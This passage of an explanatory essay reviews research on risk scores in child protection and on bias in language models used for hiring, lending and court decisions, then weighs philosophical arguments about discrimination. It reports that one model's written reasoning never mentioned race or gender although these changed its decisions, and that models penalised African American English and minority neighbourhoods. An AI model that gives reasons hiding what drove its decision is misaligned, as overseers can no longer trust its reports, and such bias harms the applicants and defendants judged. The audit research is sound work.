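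If workers had been judging Black families partly by an exaggerated group average, a low score would have given them a reason to stop doing so. Ban-the-box researchers proposed that employers do the reverse, relying more on group averages when they can't see applicants' criminal records. Gaps in later harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also fell by about half, although none of these changes is statistically significant on its own.

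Grimon and Mills couldn't test the algorithm without workers, so they estimated how it would have performed. Workers who had the score probably did better than the score alone would have, both in preventing harm and in fairness. Using the score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. Workers in this county corrected that disparity, and having the score corrected a different one in their own decisions.

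### When caseworkers disregard the score

A score can also make almost no difference. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (January 2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analyzed recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, which had just introduced a similar tool. The recordings cover 207 reports of maltreatment, some of which were randomly assigned to teams that could see the score.

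When the score matched what the team already thought, the workers noted it with satisfaction and never questioned it. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated them because they had to decide yes or no. "That's a very neutral number for me," one worker said of a 12. The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who later entered foster care, which would have helped, but the workers discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

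When the score conflicted with their own judgment, workers usually explained it away. They argued that it relied too much on the past, gave too much weight to things like parents' drinking, or lacked context. Some of this was correct. The tool did not use the current report, so the score couldn't reflect that a child had just been injured. Other explanations were guesses. For instance, workers thought a parent's criminal record had pushed up some scores, but the tool had no data on criminal records.

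Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team was about to turn a report away, saw a high score (16 and 20, respectively) and acted on the report instead. Across the recordings, scores had no clear link to the teams' decisions.

The order of the discussion may explain part of the contrast with the randomized trial. In Douglas County, teams looked at the score after they had reached a view, so it could only confirm or contradict that view. In the other county, a team member read out the allegation and then the score before the team discussed the case. The recordings also come from the tool's first months, when many workers didn't understand it. Neither study was designed to test the effect of the order, but an agency could test it cheaply.

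The transcripts show that a team that wants to override a score can nearly always find a reason. Workers could therefore disregard scores more often for Black families without anyone noticing, though the transcripts can't show whether they did.

### Scores that change their own label

A broader study suggests that these tools have not worsened racial disparities in child protection. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, compared 121 counties in eight states and found that agencies that adopted risk tools for their investigations confirmed about 1 percent fewer cases of maltreatment. The fall was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. It could mean fewer false accusations or more missed abuse, but fewer false accusations are more likely because the fall was concentrated among lower-risk children.

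*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports the newest trial, which tested a score at a later stage and randomized 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score paid closer attention to the children with the highest predicted risk. More of those children received services or went into foster care, and there were fewer new reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

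This score also predicts whether a child will be removed from home, as Baron told StateScoop. In Northampton County, showing supervisors the score increased removals among the children it rated highest. If the county later retrains the model on those cases, removals that the score helped cause will count as evidence that it was right. A lender has a milder version of this problem when it charges borrowers it scores as high-risk a rate they can't afford. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by checking their score against hospital records, which the model didn't use and the social workers couldn't see.

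## Language models that read names, dialect and biography

Child protection scores, like the PSA, use a fixed list of recorded facts. A name or an accent that isn't on the list can't affect the score, which is one reason to expect a formula to discriminate less than a judge who sees the defendant. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes in whole documents, such as résumés and police reports, that contain names, addresses, ways of speaking and life stories. In the notation of the bail example, much of U and ε becomes part of the model's input. The model could take account of a good excuse for a missed court date that a checklist would leave out, but its output could also change with the defendant's name.

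Companies already sell such tools. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) describes software that gives prosecutors a first draft of possible charges.

### Changing one cue at a time

The standard test of a language model resembles Agan and Starr's experiment with paired job applications. Researchers give the model the same file twice, change one cue, and repeat this with thousands of files. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, paired invented applicants who differed only in having a distinctively Black or white name. They asked 14 models whether to call each applicant for a phone interview, using about 6,000 real American job postings. Their measure is:

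gap = share of white-named applicants called − share of Black-named applicants called

The gap depends only on pairs in which the two applicants got different answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510, out of 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points.

This test detects disparate treatment but can miss disparate impact, such as the effect of marking down everyone with a break between jobs. The files are also artificial and often shorter and simpler than real applications, and a model may not read a cue as the researchers intended.

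### Names on job applications

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model in Gao and colleagues' audit that clearly favoured white or male applicants. Later models favoured Black and female applicants or showed no clear gap.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.12 points in favour of white names | 1.92 points in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | No clear gap | 5.80 points in favour of women |
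| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 1.04 points in favour of Black names | 2.12 points in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |

The largest racial gap among the later models was 3.01 points in favour of Black names. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment at 108 large American companies in which applicants with white names heard back 1.6 points more often than applicants to the same employer with Black names. The companies and the models screened different applications, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that the newer models don't favour white names as human recruiters do, but some favour Black names, which is also disparate treatment.

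Racial and gender gaps in a model's hiring decisions can grow when the test becomes more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no gap when they gave models a simple test and told them not to discriminate. Then they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. These changes produced gaps of up to 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The racial gap for one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11.

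The gaps were hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when the prompt included details about Meta. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but adding the top-10-percent rule brought it back.

The models' stated reasons didn't reveal that race or gender had affected their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

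A model that favours women for interviews may still suggest paying them less. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate salaries. All five gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent depending on the model. When GPT-4o mini acted as a recruiter, the difference was $899.

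Besides changing names and pronouns between versions, the researchers described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic." Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the pay gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. Racial gaps in salary were less consistent across models.

The wording of the job advertisement can also affect scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), an audit of six open models, reports that assertive wording lowered women's scores and that coded hints of exclusion lowered non-white candidates' scores. But the main cause was a label in the prompt stating the person's demographic group, which an employer could leave out.

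### The same message in another dialect

Names are an obvious cue to test, and so an obvious one for developers to correct for, but dialect is less obvious. African American English has its own consistent grammar. For example, "She be working late" means that she usually works late, not that she is working late now.

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked language models to judge people only by how they spoke. The models were more likely to suggest that speakers of African American English have less prestigious jobs, be convicted of crimes and be sentenced to death. The same models described African Americans much more positively when asked about them directly. Training with human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, did not remove the prejudice and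 could make it harder to see.

The finding still held for models available in early 2026. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested how 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to names and dialect. The models answered yes or no to questions such as whether a person seemed hireable. Black names raised the share of yes answers to that question by 3.1 percentage points on average, while writing the same introduction in African American English lowered it by 30.5 points. All 19 models showed both patterns, although the dialect penalty was statistically clear in only 14.

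An auditor who tested only names would therefore conclude that these models slightly favour Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points to causes earlier in the process, where filters remove much African American English from training data and the models that grade answers during training tend to give it lower scores.

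Törnberg's estimate comes from only 15 pairs of introductions written for the experiment, and a real applicant might use fewer features of the dialect in a message to an employer. Americans hold prejudices about this dialect too, and Törnberg didn't ask recruiters to judge the same texts, so the test can't show whether they would have been fairer.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 real tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version. Models rated the content of the original tweets as less intelligent and more aggressive. The gap grew when a model was given both versions together, which is a concern for employers who ask a model to rank candidates. Telling the model which dialect each tweet was in widened the gap further, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that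 models showed less prejudice when race was explicit.

Choosing a model from another country is unlikely to avoid bias against speakers of African American English. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models from several parts of the world. Nine had elevated negative associations with these speakers as neighbours, and all ten had such associations with them as roommates.

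### The neighbourhood in a mortgage file

In lending, the cue can be an address. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each application to four small open models twice, once as recorded and once with the neighbourhood details replaced by those of a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same.

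Three of the four models rejected the original version significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where one model rejected 54.7 percent of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods but 34.0 percent of the same applications when the neighbourhood was changed to a mostly white one. The fourth model's decisions barely changed, but when it rejected both versions, it usually gave more reasons for rejecting the original, which leaves the applicant with more to fix before applying again.

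The test is demanding because the prompt stated the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood. A lender could omit that figure, although a model might still infer it from an address. The researchers also used only applications that lenders had rejected, and nobody knows how those lenders would have treated the versions with a white neighbourhood. The study therefore shows that these models react to a neighbourhood's racial makeup, but not that they react more than loan officers do.

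### Judges, jurors and models with the same case

The best comparisons give people and models the same file. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 American federal judges decided an appeal against a war crimes conviction. Some judges read about a remorseful defendant who had worked for reconciliation after the war, and others about one who mocked the court. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question, which was the same for both. The experiment also varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction. The table shows how often the judges and GPT-4o upheld the conviction when the earlier ruling supported it.

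| Defendant | Judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Unsympathetic | 100% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | About 40% | 100% |

The life story affected the judges' decisions but not GPT-4o's, even when Posner and Saran told the model that real judges take sympathy into account. No judge mentioned sympathy when explaining the decision. The percentages are imprecise because the 31 judges were divided among four versions of the case, but the difference in how the judges and the model responded to sympathy is statistically clear. A model would not necessarily make a better sentencing judge, since remorse can be a legitimate reason for mercy in sentencing.

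*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a sexual assault case that human mock jurors had already judged. The models convicted 21 percent of the time and the people 49 percent, but both were harsher on white defendants. For the models, being white multiplied the odds of conviction by 1.58, which would raise an 18 percent chance to about 26 percent. This was partly because the models rated white defendants as more typical sex offenders. With a different crime, a stereotype might work against Black defendants instead.

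Models may also be more consistent than judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentencing decisions and found that every model came closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves did. That consistency would make a sentence depend less on which judge hears the case. But if judges as a group are too harsh on Black defendants, a model that matches their average will be too.

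Some models decide cases badly whatever the person's race, which is a more basic problem than racial bias. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) used bail cases to test models that can process photographs. The models denied bail to most of the people who deserved it, whether Black or white, male or female. When Pulvino and colleagues changed suspects' names and races in 20 real police reports, GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations showed no stark racial difference, but it recommended prosecution even when the police had clearly violated the suspect's rights.

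A model that treats everyone equally harshly can still preserve a racial gap. Suppose police make 30 unjustified arrests of Black people and 10 of white people. A careful prosecutor would drop all 40 cases, but one who followed a model that always recommends charges would prosecute all of them, and so would wrongly prosecute three times as many Black people as white people.

### Redaction, instructions and changes inside the model

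The simplest remedy is to remove the cue before the text reaches the model. But the remaining details can still reveal race, as Walia and colleagues found with redacted police reports.

Some clues to a person's race are also useful information. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni group. The models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges such as Morehouse. An employer could delete the college too, but would then lose a fact about the applicant's education. Dialect is harder to remove because it can run through every sentence. A program could rewrite each statement in standard English, but that could change what the person meant.

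Instructions not to discriminate are easy to add but unreliable. Karvonen and Marks tried four, which worked in the simple tests but failed in the realistic ones. An employer who tested an instruction only on simple files could wrongly conclude that it prevented discrimination. The mortgage audit tested three instructions, one of which told the models to ignore the neighbourhood's racial makeup. None consistently reduced the gaps, and in some cases the gaps grew.

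Changing the model itself has worked better for names. A language model represents text as lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these numbers for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction that tracks race. Suppose texts about white people average 2 along this direction and texts about Black people average 6. The edit sets every text's value along the direction to the midpoint, 4, and leaves the model's other information in place. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender.

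In the realistic hiring tests, this edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when a college was the only clue to race. It lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. However, the edit requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an employer using a closed commercial model doesn't have.

Kondapally and colleagues retrained a model to give both dialect versions of a tweet the same ratings. The gaps shrank for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement often disappeared when it compared the two versions side by side.

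## Whether a smaller disparity is a smaller wrong

Retraining a model can shrink a racial gap, and so can replacing a judge's hunch with a checklist. But a smaller gap doesn't prove that a court wrongs fewer people. As a moral argument, the case for risk scores runs like this:

1. Someone has to predict what a defendant will do. If a court has no score, a judge makes the forecast alone.
2. A formula treats like cases more alike than a judge does.
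3. Treating like cases differently wrongs whoever gets the worse treatment.
4. So a court that uses the formula wrongs fewer people.

Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms*, support the claim about like cases in the usual way, by noting that human decision makers may unknowingly treat someone more harshly because of race or gender, or let irrelevant considerations sway them.

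The argument depends on which cases count as alike. New York's race-blind model gave everyone with the same score the same recommendation, yet it had a larger racial gap than the judges did among people who would behave the same way. The argument also assumes that treating like cases differently is the only wrong, or at least the main one, and its critics point to others.

### Judging a person by what other people did

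In 1997 an American appeals court reviewed the sentence of Charles Shonubi, who had smuggled heroin into the country on eight trips. To estimate how much he had carried in total, prosecutors used average seizures from other smugglers arrested at the same airport. The court sent the case back because the figures related "to drug trafficking generally and not to Shonubi specifically."

In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen (2021) discusses the case because every risk score rests on the same kind of inference. The shoplifter's score of 5 out of 6 reflects how often police arrested other people with records like his. Critics say that judging him by other people's arrests violates his right to be treated as an individual.

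Few philosophers think that this right forbids generalising altogether. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that it requires respect for a person's autonomy instead. For Jorgensen, it is a right to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of criminal law, so one person's crimes can't justify imposing extra costs on somebody else. She allows courts to use a fact as a predictor only under three conditions:

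- People can deliberately control whether the fact is true of them.
- The public knows that courts use it, and understands how well enough to object.
- Any extra burden that people can't avoid is outweighed by benefits to those same people.

The PSA meets the condition about openness but not the one about control, because it adds points for youth. Jorgensen also rules out race, gender, neighbourhood, income, education and earlier contact with the police.

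Defenders of scores reply that judges generalise too. Liu and Liang (2020) point out that evidence that seems to be about one person can still depend on statistics about others. Hearing someone call another person "sweetie" suggests that the two are a couple only because people who use the word usually are. Similarly, a judge who releases a man because he looks sorry relies on a belief about how people who look sorry behave. Huda (2025), in *Digitalizing Discrimination*, cites research on English probation officers who treated the same fact, such as family ties, as a sign of higher risk in Asian offenders and lower risk in white ones.

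The reply succeeds against anyone who would give the forecast back to judges. What survives is a limit on the facts that either a judge or a formula may use, and that limit is easier to enforce on a formula. A county can delete the points for age, but the judge will still see a young man. (At sentencing in Virginia this worked in young people's favour, because judges were more lenient with them than the checklist was.)

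Jorgensen also warns against comparing a tool only with biased judges, because courts rarely replace judges with a tool. The most natural instruction to a judge is that a high score can be enough to detain someone but isn't necessary. Suppose that, among 100 harmless Black defendants, a judge would jail 20 and a formula would flag 20, with 10 people on both lists. Among 100 harmless white defendants, the judge would jail 10 and the formula would flag 10, with 5 on both lists. If either the judge's assessment or the formula's flag is enough for jail, the court jails 30 Black and 15 white defendants. The gap is 10 percentage points for the judge or the formula alone, but 15 when the court uses both.

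### Poverty and family background

Sonja Starr makes a narrower version of the same complaint when she objects to sentencing people based on demographic and economic traits. In *Statistical Discrimination* (2023), she writes that the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let generalisations about groups excuse discrimination that would otherwise be illegal. Yet the justice system has embraced such generalisations.

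The traits in question go well beyond income. Some tools can give a person a higher score because of financial stress, parental neglect, experiences of domestic violence, or crimes committed by friends or relatives (Dancy 2026, *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*). Deborah Hellman imagines a prisoner called Brett, whose father and older brother are in prison. If having relatives who committed crimes predicts reoffending, a parole board that wants the best forecast will count it against him, although he didn't choose his family.

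Judges also learn about a defendant's family and finances, but a judge who is thinking about blame may see a hard childhood as a reason for mercy, whereas a formula that predicts crime can only add points for it. In Skeem and colleagues' experiment, judges were harsher on the poor defendant only when they had risk information, so a court may do better on this point without the score.

Starr's objection is strong, but it applies only to tools that use these traits, and the PSA doesn't. Virginia later stopped using two of them, with no visible effect on racial disparities in sentencing, so the case for leaving such traits out rests more on principle than on measured results.

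### Records that an injustice produced

Criminal history may reflect what others did to a person as well as what he did, so it may not be the fairer input it appears to be. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, starts with the example of a life insurance company. A woman whose partner has abused her is more likely than other women to die in the coming year, so an accurate premium for her would be higher. If the company charges her that premium, the abuse that already harmed her also costs her money.

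Hellman says that someone compounds an injustice when they use it, or its direct effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the victim even worse off. She thinks this always counts against the decision, though other reasons can outweigh it. She thinks they don't outweigh it when insurers discriminate against victims of domestic violence, and she cites a count of 42 states that ban at least some of this discrimination.

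Better data would help where over-policing has inflated arrest records, but injustice can also make a prediction of high risk accurate. Someone who went to a bad school and then faced discrimination from employers may really be more likely to miss loan payments. A more accurate model would still put them at a disadvantage because of that treatment.

This objection applies equally to a judge who reads the same record. A judge who jails a man because of arrests that over-policing produced compounds the injustice just as a formula would. In a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*, Hellman said that people and algorithms can both compound injustice, and that "what is new is the scope of these problems."

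A judge could in principle discount a record that over-policing had inflated. Judges in Virginia showed little sign of doing this, and they gave Black defendants longer sentences than white defendants with the same score.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding is a separate wrong. Suppose a state gives prisoners a personality test that predicts violence, and one man does badly because of abuse he suffered as a child. The state is interested in his personality, which would predict violence whatever had caused it. Eidelson thinks the state owes him what it owes any other prisoner who is equally dangerous, equally badly off and equally responsible for his situation. Criminal history would likewise predict reoffending even in a just society, so a court that uses it isn't exploiting an injustice.

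That seems right when the record is accurate, but it is less convincing when over-policing has inflated the record, because some of the points then come from the injustice. Lippert-Rasmussen also argues, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, that part of the appeal of Hellman's principle comes from a different duty. Eidelson suggests one candidate, a general duty not to add to the burdens of people who are already badly off through no fault of their own.

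Eidelson's own objection concerns future effects. When a visible group has most of a society's disadvantages, people start to treat membership in the group as a sign of those disadvantages. Its members then expect rejection and may invest less in skills, which makes the stereotype more accurate. Decisions based on accurate forecasts reinforce this cycle, even if the forecasts are perfect and the original inequality arose innocently.

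On this view, a decision should be judged only by its effects, and narrowing a gap can have worse effects than leaving it. Eidelson gives the example of a bank that relaxes its lending criteria to approve more Black applicants. If many of them default and lose their homes, the change may deepen the inequality it was meant to reduce.

Huq proposes a similar test for criminal justice. A court should ask what net burden an algorithm places on a racial minority, including the children of people it jails, and what it does to racial inequality in the long run. That can give a different answer from the size of the gap, as in this hypothetical court:

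| Who decides | Black defendants jailed | White defendants jailed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 10 points |
| Formula | 22 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 12 points |

If crime stays the same, the formula jails fewer Black defendants, although the racial gap grows. Huda rejects this kind of trade-off, arguing that a smaller prison population can't justify greater racial inequality. But in the example, rejecting the formula would keep eight Black defendants in jail to make the ratio more equal, and it is hard to see how that would benefit them.

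Jorgensen gives a better reason for caution. Once a reform has spared most people, and those who still suffer are mainly poor or powerless, the majority may lose interest in fixing the remaining problems, so she says a partial fix "may well be worse than doing nothing." This is a guess about politics, and a county could test it by tracking whether support for bail reform fades after jails begin to empty.

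### Contempt or harm

Suppose a judge despises Black defendants and so needlessly jails 5 in every 100 of them. In the next county, a court using a formula trained on skewed arrest records needlessly jails 10 in every 100, though nobody there wishes them ill. Which is the greater wrong depends on what makes discrimination wrong.

On one view, the wrong depends on what the treatment conveys. Hellman holds that classifying people by race usually demeans them and a neutral rule with a disparate impact is far less likely to do so. In a 2015 book, Eidelson argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect for someone's personhood. By these standards, the judge is worse. Hellman describes Lippert-Rasmussen as objecting to discrimination because of its bad consequences, and by that standard the formula is worse.

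Release rates can't measure everything that matters to the first group. Jorgensen cites an analysis of traffic stops in Oakland, California, in which officers spoke less respectfully to Black people than to white people, even after the researchers accounted for the seriousness of the offence and the outcome of the stop. A formula would spare people that disrespect even if it produced the same outcomes.

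The judge and the formula are less different than they may seem, for two reasons. First, Arnold and colleagues found that false beliefs explained the bias of bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia better than dislike did. A judge who sincerely overestimates a group's risk makes much the same mistake as a formula with a bad label. Second, although a formula has no attitudes, the people who choose it do. Eidelson argues that an employer who ignores the disparate impact of its selection process can show a troubling willingness to keep an unequal society as it is. The same criticism could apply to a county that keeps using a formula it knows is skewed.

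A formula has one moral advantage whatever the size of the gap, which is that it can't despise anyone. But this advantage is limited. If a court jails a man needlessly, he loses his job whether or not anyone thought badly of him. If using a formula does this to twice as many people, the absence of contempt does little to justify it.

### One error everywhere

A formula's mistakes can affect far more people than one judge's. Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody, but that arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when the same algorithm, or a set of algorithms built on the same data, shuts a person out of many opportunities at once.

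Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified applicant is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 1 in 5. Qualified applicants average two wrongful rejections either way, but with a shared model, a fifth of them are rejected by all ten employers and the rest by none.

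Human mistakes aren't independent either. Employers who share a stereotype will turn away the same applicants, as happened to Black applicants in New Jersey and New York after employers removed the question about convictions from job applications. Still, recruiters' quirks vary, so an applicant one recruiter dislikes can try elsewhere.

A defendant can't take his case to nine other judges. Variety among judges makes his outcome depend partly on which one he gets, as in Harris County, without giving him a second chance. The objection is therefore much stronger in hiring and lending than in a single bail hearing, where one consistent rule removes that unfairness and the defendant loses little.

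The argument regains some strength when applied to a whole criminal case. *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law* (Ravid 2026) describes risk tools as gatekeepers at both ends of the criminal process. If an inflated arrest record raises a man's risk score at bail, sentencing and parole, the tools repeat the same error three times, even if three different companies built them. Judges who read the same record may also repeat the error, though perhaps less consistently.

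### Using risk to decide who gets help

Most of these objections assume that a high score has bad consequences for the person scored. Huda, like Mayson, would have the state treat a high score as a sign of unmet need and respond with support, such as drug treatment or help finding work. False positives like those among Black defendants in Broward County would then bring people extra support. Holder, too, distinguished between using scores to set sentences and using them to assign programmes.

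Responding to high scores with help instead of detention would do more for wrongly flagged people than most changes to the formula. But people whose scores understate their risk would miss out on that help. Help can also become a punishment if a judge makes it compulsory and jails people who miss appointments. And a bail judge would still have to decide what to do immediately about a man who seems likely to hurt someone.

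Some critics would give up prediction at sentencing altogether. Huda cites the criminologist Michael Tonry, who argues that longer sentences for higher-risk people violate proportionality, fairness, equal treatment and parsimony, the principle that a court should punish no more than it needs to. Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, reaches a similar view from negative retributivism, which holds that nobody should suffer more punishment than they deserve. If these critics are right, making forecasts fairer can't justify longer sentences based on them.

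This challenges the first premise of the argument for scores. Someone does have to predict at a bail hearing, because the legal question is whether the defendant will come back. A sentencing judge, however, could consider only the crime and the blame it deserves. That judge would avoid the objections to prediction, but could still blame a Black defendant more than a white one who had done the same thing.
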